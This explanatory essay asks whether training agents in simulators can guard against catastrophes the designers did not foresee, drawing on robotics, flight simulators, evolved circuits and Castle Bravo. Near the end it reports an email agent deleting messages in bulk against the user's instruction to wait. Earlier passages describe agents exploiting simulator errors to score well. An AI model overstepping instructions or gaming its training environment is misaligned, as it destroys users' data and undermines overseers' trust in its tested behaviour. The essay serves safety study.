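# Whether a simulator can contain the catastrophes its designers did not foresee

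## What does exploring in a simulator first assume about danger?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The software, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The surroundings then change state and the cycle repeats. Over many cycles the agent learns a policy, which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as a mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward the agent can expect. The method suits problems in which it is easier to judge a behaviour than to write one down.

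An agent has to explore, which means trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. If it always took the action it currently rated best, it would never find out whether another was better. The common methods of exploring ignore danger. Some occasionally pick an action at random, and others treat every untried action as promising. In a video game, the worst result is a lost life, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that cleans an office. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try touching a wet mop to an electrical outlet.

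A standard game-playing agent of the 2010s made on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff, according to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). These mistakes are harmless in a game. Here, a catastrophe means an outcome so bad that even one occurrence in the world is unacceptable, and an agent cannot learn to avoid one by first causing it. Saunders and colleagues, in *Trial without Error* (2017), therefore called an agent safe only if it never takes a catastrophic action during training, and concluded that reinforcement learning alone cannot meet that standard.

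A simulator is a program, hand-written or learned from data, that computes what would follow from an agent's actions without the agent having to take them in the real world. In simulate-first exploration, the agent explores and fails in the simulator before it acts anywhere else. Engineers can repeat the same slip of a robot's grip a thousand times, and a simulated fall breaks no hardware, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's monograph *Physical AI* (2026) points out. Engineers can also restart a run from a saved moment and change one thing to see whether the outcome changes.

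According to the monograph, a simulated dataset needs a rule that gives the next state from the present state and action, a model of what the sensors report, starting situations and tasks, and a test of whether a run succeeded. Safety also requires a harm test, which is the rule or judge that decides whether a simulated outcome counts as harmful. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei released simulated environments that keep the harm test separate from the reward. Each kind of harm has its own cost function and a limit d set by the designers. A policy π is admissible only if its expected cost J(π) is at or below d for every kind of harm. They argued that a designer who uses a single score has to guess how heavily to penalize danger relative to success. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large,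 the agent may learn nothing.

Language models now learn in much the same way. In an early 2026 newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain described how companies train them inside copies of ordinary software, such as an imitation of the Airbnb website. The model clicks and types, a grader scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over a billion dollars on such environments within a year.

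### The proposal of 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed "Simulated Exploration" among several routes to safe exploration, along with human oversight, learning from demonstrations and free movement within a region known to be safe. They argued briefly that the more of its exploration an agent does in simulation, "the less opportunity there is for catastrophe". They conceded that some exploration in the world will probably always be necessary, because many complex situations "cannot be perfectly captured by a simulator". They suggested that an agent might learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the world. They left open how to update a policy safely from simulated runs that misrepresent its consequences.

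This is a modest claim that catastrophes will be reduced, not eliminated. The conservative second stage is harder to assess because its value depends on what the agent is conservative about. An agent that slows down everywhere gains some protection against every kind of danger, but one that slows down only where it learned in the simulator to expect trouble is cautious only about the dangers the simulator contained.

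Amodei and colleagues also discussed the older practice of writing safeguards by hand, such as programming a robot helicopter to override its learned policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. They judged that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. For an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, they thought the list of possible failures was too long to write, and they wanted a more principled approach.

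Simulated exploration relies on a similar condition. In training, the agent maximises its expected reward over simulated runs. An outcome with a penalty L changes that expectation by p × L, where p is the probability of the outcome under the simulator's rules and the agent's current policy. If p is zero in the simulator, or the designers have set L to zero, the outcome has no influence on what the agent learns, however terrible it would be in the world. Training also uses a finite number of runs, so an outcome with a small positive p may never occur in them, in which case it doesn't affect learning either.

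Exploring in a simulator first requires less foresight about danger than writing safeguards by hand. Designers of a helicopter simulator don't have to list the ways to crash. They supply gravity, lift, wind and obstacles, and the program works out what the combinations lead to, including some that nobody had in mind. But the designers do have to supply those factors, along with a harm test that recognises the result. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives, as the first step in moving a policy from simulation to the world, designing a simulation that represents "all variables relevant" to the application. For ordinary performance, an engineer can get close to this by trial and error, because a missing variable causes visible failures, such as a robot dropping things. For a catastrophe, the designer needs to know which variables are relevant before the first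 accident.

### A robot in a warehouse

As an invented example, a robot carries parcels from shelves to a packing station at up to two metres a second, in aisles it shares with workers. Its designers want it to learn its own routes, speeds and grip strength. Their simulator contains the shelves, the floor, people who walk about, and parcels of various sizes and weights. The agent earns reward for each delivery and loses a little for each second. The harm test registers any collision with a person. A catastrophe can be missing from this simulator in four ways, described below in the order a danger would pass through the program, from its rules to its scoring.

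Suppose that one parcel holds a pressurised can, and that a hard grip can puncture it and fill the aisle with an irritant vapour. The simulator models a parcel as a box with a weight but no contents, so p is zero, and the agent can squeeze boxes ten million times without releasing any gas. A box of books and a box of aerosol cans are the same simulated object. That object is a blind spot, which is a simulator state that represents several real states, where the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of them.

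The vapour is a realistic hazard. In December 2018 an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and medical crews treated another 30 at the scene (Youn, 2018, *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, ABC News). The accident isn't evidence about simulators, because the official account described the puncture but not how anyone had programmed the machine. Firefighters in Haslet, Texas, had responded to a similar incident at a nearby Amazon facility in 2015, according to *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn't its first* (Fox Business). So an unmodelled cause need not be an unknown unknown, a hazard that nobody has thought of. The designers of the invented robot could leave out the vapour even though fire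 departments had already responded to real incidents like it.

The simulator does include floor friction, but its designers set the coefficient μ at 0.6, while the real floor, which is polished and dusty, has a coefficient of 0.2. A robot that brakes as hard as the floor allows needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed and g is the acceleration of gravity. At two metres a second, that is about 34 centimetres in the simulator and 102 centimetres in the warehouse. An agent that has learned to brake half a metre from a worker stops in time in the simulator, but in the warehouse it slides into the worker at roughly 1.4 metres a second. The simulator can represent both skids and collisions, and the harm test would register the blow, so the only error is the value of μ.

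Wrong numbers are the easiest of these problems to fix. *Real-DRL* (2025), a paper on training robots in the real world, separates known unknowns, such as random noise of unidentified size, from unknown unknowns. Friction is a known unknown, because the designers know they need a value and can measure one. Engineers do this by calibration, adjusting the simulator's parameters until its motions match recorded ones. *Physical AI* sets out the limits of this method. The recordings have to exercise the mechanism in question. A grasp that never slips reveals little about sliding friction, and a week of gentle driving could likewise leave the error in place. Adjusting parameters also can't repair a model that lacks the mechanism altogether, so calibration would correct the floor's friction but do nothing about the vapour.

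The simulated people have knees, so the program could compute what happens when the robot meets a worker crouching to pick up a label. But the routine that sets up each run only places people on their feet, and the agent learns to recognise a person by a tall shape. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators typically represent humans as simplified agents with predefined patterns of movement. The problem here is poor coverage, the share of situations that matter which the simulated runs reach. Realistic frequencies do not fix it by themselves. If a worker crouches in one run in 100,000 on average, the chance that the agent has never met a crouching worker after 100,000 runs is still 37 per cent, or (1 − 1/100,000) to the power of 100,000. The designers can put a kneeling worker into every tenth run, but only if they have thought of that case.

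Lastly, the agent may damage the parcel itself. Dropping a parcel wastes time, but crushing one carries no penalty, so the agent learns to grip hard. The simulator may compute the collapse of the cardboard correctly thousands of times, but the harm test looks only for collisions with people, and the reward is the same whatever shape the box arrives in. If the box holds the only dose of a medicine that a patient needs that day, the result is a catastrophe that the agent has practised in simulation. Amodei and colleagues described the same failure in a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalise breaking it, but there are a great many other things the robot could damage.

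More accurate physics would not help with the crushed parcel, because errors in the physics did not cause the problem, but a human judge might help. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), an agent trained with a method that learns its simulator from data and learns what counts as safe from people. The method cut instances of unsafe behaviour to about a tenth of what reinforcement learning typically requires. It assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. This assumption is reasonable for a flattened box but less so for an invisible vapour.

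Published classifications divide the problem differently. *Physical AI* sorts simulator errors by component, into the rules of motion, the sensors, the range of situations and the test of success. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents built on language models, and one of its examples resembles that of the crouching worker. Tests of whether a model can operate other software mostly use English requests. When the requests were in Chinese, the error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent, and that of the open model Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but then filled in Chinese values where the software expected English ones. A bad tool call is seldom a catastrophe, but the same kind of error could cause one if the agent deletes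 files or moves money.

People who favour simulating first can accept all four cases. They think simulation should be compared with letting an agent make its mistakes in the real world, and by that standard every danger a simulator contains is a gain. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that a simulator cannot replicate the world exactly and does not need to, because a policy can be robust to the differences. Legged robots trained entirely in simulation, under deliberately varied conditions, now routinely walk in the real world without further training. Designers can also search for dangers deliberately. *Go-Explore* (2019), which introduced an algorithm for reaching hard-to-find states, suggests searching a simulator for as diverse a collection of catastrophes as possible, then using that collection to train agents to act more carefully in the real world. Other safeguards would then have fewer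 dangers to handle, namely those the simulator still omits.

Sceptics reply that the omitted dangers matter most, because designers could have guarded against the others anyway. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, calls training in a sandbox the most straightforward answer to unsafe exploration, but objects that no simulation will ever model all the relevant features of the world, so some risk of extremely harmful action remains after release, however good the training. He adds that people want a released system to keep learning, which means it keeps exploring, with data its makers no longer control. In 2019, Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating humans would push training into the real world. In March 2026, the coding-tool company Cursor gave that reason for training its model on live exchanges with customers, writing that simulating users "unavoidably introduces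 modeling error". Sceptics can also point out that agents sometimes score well in a simulator by exploiting its inaccuracies, in which case a spotless simulated record may result from the same errors that make the policy dangerous.

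## Why can more training in a simulator not reveal what it leaves out?

Running a simulator for longer helps with events that are rare in it, but not with events it leaves out, such as a pressurised can bursting. Suppose no parcel in one warehouse holds such a can, but a few in another do. If the designers use the same simulator for both, the simulated runs follow the same probabilities, so any method that learns only from those runs will arrive at the same policy for both warehouses, however many runs it gets. If the right grip differs between them, that policy is wrong for at least one.

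### States the agent cannot tell apart

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, defined blind spots formally. In their set-up, an overseer can see which real state lies behind a simulator state and judge the agent's actions. The function A(r, a) equals 1 if action a is unacceptable in real state r, and 0 if it is acceptable. Let π(s) be the action that the agent has learned to take in simulator state s. Then s is a blind spot, written B(s) = 1, if

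∃ r that maps to s such that A(r, π(s)) = 1.

One bad real state behind s is enough, however many good ones share it.

One example is a driving simulator that teaches an agent to steer, turn and stop but contains no emergency vehicles. On a real road, the agent cannot distinguish a scene with an ambulance from one without, so it confidently keeps driving when it should pull over. A common precaution is to have an agent slow down or ask for help when its estimates are uncertain, but an agent that has passed simulated cars a million times has no reason to be uncertain about the next one.

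Real driving experience alone does not fix the policy either. As long as an ambulance and ordinary traffic look the same to the agent, it will respond to both in the same way. If a few encounters with ambulances make it more likely to pull over, it will also pull over more often for ordinary traffic, which is dangerous too.

A single unacceptable label proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable labels proves that it isn't, because the next real state that looks the same to the agent may be the bad one. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the vehicles an agent takes for a large white car is an ambulance. An overseer who checks 1,000 encounters has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong ((1 − 1/10,000)^1,000), so a clean record is very weak evidence against a danger this rare, although it does make a common one unlikely.

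### Asking someone who can see the difference

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained a separate model to predict where the policy would fail, without changing the policy itself. They first collected labels from an overseer in the target environment. The overseer could give corrections, by watching the agent and interrupting unacceptable actions, or demonstrations, by performing the task while the agent noted where it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are easier to obtain but more ambiguous, since two different actions can both be acceptable. With either method, the agent can attach a label only to the simulator state it perceives, so one state may collect contradictory labels.

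An algorithm then reconciled the labels. It estimated how common blind spots were and how often each kind of label was misleading, used those estimates to revise its guess about every state, and repeated the cycle until the estimates stopped changing. A classifier learned from the revised labels to predict blind spots among states that nobody had labelled. Blind spots are rare, so a classifier can look accurate by predicting that every state is safe. The researchers therefore repeated the blind-spot examples in the training data and used held-back data to set the risk threshold. Once deployed, the agent asked the overseer what to do whenever the predicted risk exceeded that threshold.

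They tested the method in two video games, using an altered version of each game to represent the real world. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The altered game added bad fruit, which the agent could not distinguish from good fruit, and the agent lost 100 points if the paddle was directly beneath it. The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of blind spots it catches. A perfect score is 1. The classifier scored 0.994 on states it had not seen when a strict overseer labelled states picked at random. But real overseers don't comment on random states. The classifier scored 0.520 with a lenient overseer who corrected only serious mistakes, and 0.152 with demonstrations that the overseer reviewed afterwards.

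In the other game, FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. The altered version penalised flying high near copper pipes, but the agent could not see what the pipes were made of. With the lenient overseer, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 on average, and one that always asked scored 12.7. After training on corrections, the agent asked 14 per cent of the time and scored −125. After training on reviewed demonstrations, it scored −373, worse than never asking. In those demonstrations the overseer had flown low, where the agent's choices were acceptable, so the classifier marked the opening states as safe and the agent flew high without asking.

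Corrections also leave a gap, because a competent overseer intervenes before the agent reaches the worst states, so those states never receive a label. In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) estimated how the game moves from state to state and passed the warnings forward to states the agent would have reached, which improved the results in Catcher. They also replaced the ideal demonstrator with one who acted acceptably but not perfectly. The more varied labels raised the accuracy of the reconciling step from 0.477 to 0.929, yet the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. Because the method underestimated how common blind spots were, it set its alarm threshold badly, and the agent asked for help 15 per cent of the time instead of 29.

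The approach assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can perceive. An agent with no concept of an ambulance may still register a vehicle's size or colour. The assumption held by design in Catcher, because bad fruit fell only on the right-hand side of the screen and the agent could see where fruit was falling. In the invented warehouse, a parcel with an aerosol can may have the same size, weight and wrapping as a parcel of books. The classifier would then have no way to tell them apart, and an overseer who can't see inside the box couldn't label it correctly either.

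Recalibrating a simulator with routine operating data can also miss what it leaves out. In *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) describe a retailer who orders the same quantity every week, sells out, and never learns whether a larger order would also have sold. They proved that if the world changes only in how it responds to actions the policy never takes, recalibrating from the policy's own data can't detect the change. Someone has to try the other action and risk a worse result. If a simulator wrongly treats a hard grip as harmless, a year of data from a warehouse robot that only grips gently won't correct the error, and it will still be there when the designers retrain the robot for speed.

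### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how much reward can be lost to a blind spot, which the definition of a blind spot doesn't measure. The lemma compares the value of one policy in two models of the same task. Value is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by g to the power of t, where the discount factor g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0.99, rewards more than a few hundred steps away hardly count, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − g) = 100.

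Let d be the largest total variation distance between the models' predictions of the next state. This is the most by which they can disagree about the probability of any next event. Let R be the range of possible rewards in a single step. Then the two values differ by at most

g·d·R/(1 − g)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma for rewards between 0 and 1. They measure error as the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice d, so their formula converts to the one above. They also include a term for wrong rewards. If each reward in the simulator is off by up to e, the limit rises by e/(1 − g). The crushed medicine parcel is an error of this kind, because the simulator scored the outcome wrongly even though its physics was correct.

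The formula comes from running the policy in both models side by side. At each step, the runs diverge with probability at most d, so the probability that they have diverged after t steps is at most t·d. The rewards are equal until the runs diverge and differ by at most R per step afterward. Summing t·d·R, discounted by g to the power of t, over all future steps gives the formula. It slightly overstates the error because t·d eventually exceeds 1, which a probability cannot do. Lobel and Parr corrected this and obtained a limit that some pairs of models reach exactly.

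Suppose that one parcel in 10,000 holds an aerosol can, and that a hard grip punctures one in a hundred of these cans. The simulator assigns zero probability to a puncture, but in the warehouse one hard grip in a million releases gas. If the simulator is perfect in every other respect and each step is a hard grip, d is one in a million. With g = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is 0.99 × 0.000001/0.0001, or about 0.01. That is negligible compared with a possible total of 100, so the simulator is very good by most standards.

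If the worst outcome instead carries a penalty of a billion, while ordinary success still earns at most 1 per step, the limit becomes about 10 million. The physics is the same, and d is still one in a million. That limit is reached only if the catastrophe is permanent and the penalty recurs at every later step. If the damage happens once and work then resumes, the expected loss is about 99,000, which is still nearly a thousand times the most the robot could earn.

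Discounting also makes the danger look more remote than it is. Over 100 grips, the chance of a puncture is one in 10,000. But a hundred robots that each grip 500 parcels a day make a million grips in 20 days, with a 63 per cent chance of at least one puncture.

Lobel and Parr's worst-case example compares two models. One has a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other is identical except that each step has a small probability of leading to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. A simulator that omits a rare, irreversible accident differs from the world in the same way, so the lemma is not too pessimistic about such cases. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from how people train simulators, because sharper analysis of the gap would add little.

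Designers rarely know d, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including those that nobody has recorded. They can measure an average instead. A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the states that the policy visits in the simulator, but the resulting limit is twice as large. This version is more practical, but someone still has to know the true probabilities in those states, and the average can be low even when the error is large in a few of them.

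### Why the errors gather around danger

A simulator's errors are concentrated in dangerous conditions, because people avoid those conditions and so have little data to model them with. If the errors fell at random, few would involve a catastrophe. Flight simulators are a clear example of this lack of data, although their trainees are human pilots.

A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. On 12 February 2009 Continental Connection flight 3407, operated by Colgan Air, stalled on approach and crashed near Buffalo, New York. The pilot had repeatedly pulled against a device that pushes the nose down in a stall, and the angle of attack reached about 27 degrees, roughly 13 degrees past the stall. Four months later ICATEE (2009), an international committee on pilot training, listed gaps in the highest-grade simulators, including a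 lack of data on how an aircraft resists rolling in and beyond a stall. It said that extrapolating from gentler flight might not work. The US National Transportation Safety Board asked for minimum standards for simulating fully developed stalls, including a comparison with flight-test data from beyond the stall (reproduced in NTSB, *Colgan Recommendations*, 2022).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set such standards in March 2016. Until then, according to the FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016), the required stall tests mostly checked the speed at which a simulated aircraft stalled and did little to check how it handled afterwards. The new rule required models to extend at least 10 degrees past the stall. Airlines that wanted to use existing simulators for full-stall training had until 12 March 2019 to upgrade them, at an estimated cost of $72.7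 million. The hazard was already known, as an industry document had recommended the same 10-degree range since 1986.

The manufacturer Embraer explained to the FAA that data on full stalls were scarce because some are too hazardous to fly without extra equipment such as a tail parachute, and opening the parachute changes the behaviour engineers want to record. An aircraft past the stall is also unstable, so small differences at the start can lead to very different motions. Where flight tests would be unsafe, the FAA therefore accepted models built from engineering analysis and judged by expert pilots.

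Training adds its own bias because it searches for whatever scores well in the simulator. Suppose ten routes through a warehouse are equally good, and the simulator independently overrates or underrates each by one point with equal chance. Its estimates are right on average, but an agent that picks the highest score will choose an overrated route 1,023 times in 1,024. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a general proof of this effect, which it calls simulation optimisation bias. With more training, the agent compares more candidates and has more chances to find an error in its favour.

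Researchers saw this happen in Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots, where a robot that touched a wall could slide along it. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, rebuilt it in Habitat and ran nine navigation models in both places. Success in the simulator correlated at only 0.18 with success on the real robot. Heavily trained agents had learned to slide around obstacles and take shortcuts through space that no robot could cross. A real robot stops when it hits a wall, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) reports that such policies "fail disastrously" outside the simulator. After Kadian and colleagues adjusted a few settings, the correlation rose to 0.844. They could find and correct the flaw because it was safe enough to let a small robot bump into walls.

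The warehouse robot's hard grip shows that no such trick is needed when a simulator omits a catastrophe. If guarding against the missing danger takes time or effort, training removes the precaution.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. The paper proves that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, every imperfect simulator is exploitable once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies, unless the simulator's errors leave the whole ranking of policies unchanged or every policy scores the same. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

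The same work also derives how far ahead an agent can plan before a serious reversal becomes possible. The example here again sets d at one in a million and assumes that the designers can tolerate reversals worth up to one point of reward. With R = 1, the formula guarantees that reversals stay within that limit for an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps. With R = 1 billion, the guarantee covers only about one step, which leaves no room for planning.

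These results show that harmful errors can exist, but they don't show that training will find them, and recent experiments are mixed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats exploitation as a central concern for simulators learned from data, because small errors accumulate over many imagined steps and a policy can adapt to them. But in *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual rewards differed little when an agent swung up a jointed pendulum, probably because it looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow the learned model's gradients with others that sample possible plans. All of them overestimated their rewards, by between 2.05 and 2.19 at the shortest horizon, and a planner that combined the two methods exploited the model no more than sampling did. Short horizons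 keep ordinary errors small, but they cannot add a danger to which the model gives no probability at any horizon.

### Omissions that do no harm

Every useful simulator leaves out almost all the detail of the real world, and most of that detail doesn't matter. By definition, a simulator state that stands for a thousand different real states is not a blind spot if the learned action is acceptable in all of them. The warehouse program, for example, can leave out the colour of a parcel's tape. Kadian and colleagues accordingly judge a simulator by whether it predicts which policies will do better in reality.

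The FAA did not ask for simulators that reproduce stalls exactly. Pilots learn the same lesson whether the aircraft rolls 10 degrees to the left or 20 to the right, so long as they reduce the angle of attack before dealing with the roll. They do need to experience some roll in the simulator if the real aircraft tends to roll. The FAA cited *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, by Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, as evidence that approximate models, vetted by an expert pilot, can teach the recovery well enough.

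Engineers often train an agent across many variants of a simulator, with different friction, weights or lighting, so that it learns a policy that works in all of them. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, if the family of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the policy's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. Such training protects well against a wrong value of friction but, like calibration, it cannot add the vapour that the simulator leaves out.

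The disagreement is about whether designers can tell harmless omissions from dangerous ones. They cannot learn this from the simulator, because the answer depends on what happens in real states that the simulator treats as one. The FAA relied partly on evidence from outside the simulator when it judged 10 degrees to be enough. It examined flight data from the Colgan crash and from the loss of Pinnacle Airlines flight 3701 in 2004.

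## What happens when harm travels through a channel nobody modelled?

Flight simulators before 2016 modelled stalls, but poorly. The problem is harder when a simulator lacks the path that harm takes. A side channel is a physical or digital path of influence that exists in the world but not in the intended design or the model. In the invented warehouse, the air is a side channel, because it carries vapour from a punctured can to a worker's lungs and the simulator contains no air. Some of the clearest real examples come from electronics, where a researcher can take a circuit apart afterwards to see what it was using.

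### Circuits that used the rest of the room

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Ordinary oscillators take their timing from a capacitor. Layzell wanted one that used ten transistors and no capacitors and oscillated 25,000 times a second. He used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random wirings, scores each one, and builds the next generation from altered and recombined copies of the best. A computer set up every wiring on a real circuit board and measured the output.

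Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so rewarding only oscillation would have given the search no starting point. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added another reward for a steady frequency close to the target. From the start, the frequency reward applied only above 60 hertz, so that a circuit could not earn it by picking up the 50-hertz hum of British mains electricity.

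Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time, showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The signals were stable enough to pass for oscillation during each two-millisecond measurement. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input impedance that a radio needs. Many of the circuits also responded to a hand held near them, which is consistent with such a sensitive input.

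Even the genuine oscillators depended on things outside the design. Some stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits stopped when Layzell disconnected the oscilloscope, because they had been using it as a path to ground. A simulation of such a circuit worked once it included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. But when the researchers simulated the later oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, the simulated circuits still did not oscillate. A simulation can leave out a side channel that would be easy to include, because its designers do not know the channel exists.

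Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible for a simulation to produce a new sensor in this way. A programmer has to specify how each outside influence changes the state of each component, which nobody had to do for the real board. The programmer can include only the influences that seem relevant, because simulating everything would take too much computing. The possible interactions are therefore fixed before the run begins, and the search can only choose among them.

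The word "practically" matters because a program that solved the equations of electromagnetism for the whole laboratory could have contained the radio. But someone would first have had to decide that a simulation of an oscillator experiment should include the computers on the next desk. Bird and Layzell were writing about how new senses evolve, and their radio was harmless, but their argument also applies to harm because it doesn't depend on whether the missing influence is useful or dangerous.

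An earlier experiment at the same university produced a subtler case. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, using a chip whose logic cells software can rewire. The circuit could use 100 cells but no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than one cycle of the tones, and many people thought the task was impossible. After two to three weeks of evolution on the real chip, the circuit told the tones apart without visible error.

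Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing the connections back from the output ruled out about half of them. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1, leaving it fixed if performance did not suffer. The working part consisted of 32 cells. Several of these had no path to the output in the wiring diagram. Fixing the output of one of them severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell took that output as an input. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

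A simulator based on the wiring diagram would give the same output with or without those cells. An engineer who trusted it and reused the cells for something else would break the circuit.

The clamping test also shows the risk of checking omissions one at a time. Some cells in one corner each passed the automatic test because the effect of clamping a single cell was too small for it to detect. When all of them were clamped together, the loss was obvious, and Thompson had to check by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time. Simulator designers can make the same mistake when they drop details because each one seems to make no difference.

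Temperature also affected the circuit, although logic diagrams don't include it. It worked perfectly across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, but began to falter when Thompson heated the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

### The fallout forecast for Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. The test became a standard example of an incomplete model. In the usual account, repeated in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the scientists left out the reactions of lithium-7, an isotope that made up 60 per cent of the lithium in the fuel, and those reactions supplied the extra energy.

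Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got similar results with their own programs. Knowledge of lithium-7 was poor in 1954, and estimates of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July. But Bates and Chadwick speculate that the original calculations had other faults, perhaps in how they described materials under extreme conditions. They think the real reason may never be fully understood.

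The harm to people came from radioactive fallout, which overexposed about 665 islanders. The high yield was not the main cause of that harm. *Castle Bravo*, an official history (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), reports that the designers had considered 15 megatons possible and that safety planning for personnel had allowed for it. The fallout forecast had failed for a reason other than the yield.

The forecasters modelled the radioactive cloud as a cylinder 15 miles wide that reached the base of the stratosphere, at about 60,000 feet. They assumed that debris fell at about 5,000 feet an hour, so anything from above that height would take more than 12 hours to land. By then it would be widely scattered and much less radioactive. They combined this model with the forecast winds and concluded that the inhabited islands were safe.

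The real cloud rose above 115,000 feet and spread to about 100 miles across, and large particles of pulverised coral quickly fell out of it. Within five hours, potentially lethal fallout reached the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles from the explosion. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that a smaller yield would not have saved the inhabited atolls. A 7-megaton test that April also produced a stratospheric cloud that was 45 miles wide after ten minutes and still growing.

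The forecasters had tried to be cautious. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of the usual six, included finer particles than earlier studies had, and let the contamination spread further to each side. But these changes only extended quantities already in the model. None made the cylinder taller or wider, so the model still had no debris where most of the dangerous fallout came from.

Experience had also misled the planners. After the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952, researchers could account for only about 5 per cent of the debris, and the rest seemed to have stayed in the stratosphere. In July 1953 Harold Plank, who had directed the airborne sampling, reported possible fallout from the top of that cloud. Planners dismissed the question as academic because, under their model's assumptions, particles from that height should have taken too long to land. The cause was therefore not an unknown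 unknown, since the planners had already received a report of signs of it.

### An inbox too small to cause trouble

People often test software agents on a small copy of the real task first. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, was sorting her email with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. In the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages in bulk, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

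Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's explanation on his blog. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long job approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and according to Yue, that was when the agent lost her instruction to wait.

Yue is the source of this explanation, and she did not think it was complete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but she said she might have missed something. Reports of the damage also differ. Goldman wrote that the agents deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete emails. Nothing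 in Yue's account suggests that the agent recognised the test inbox as a test.

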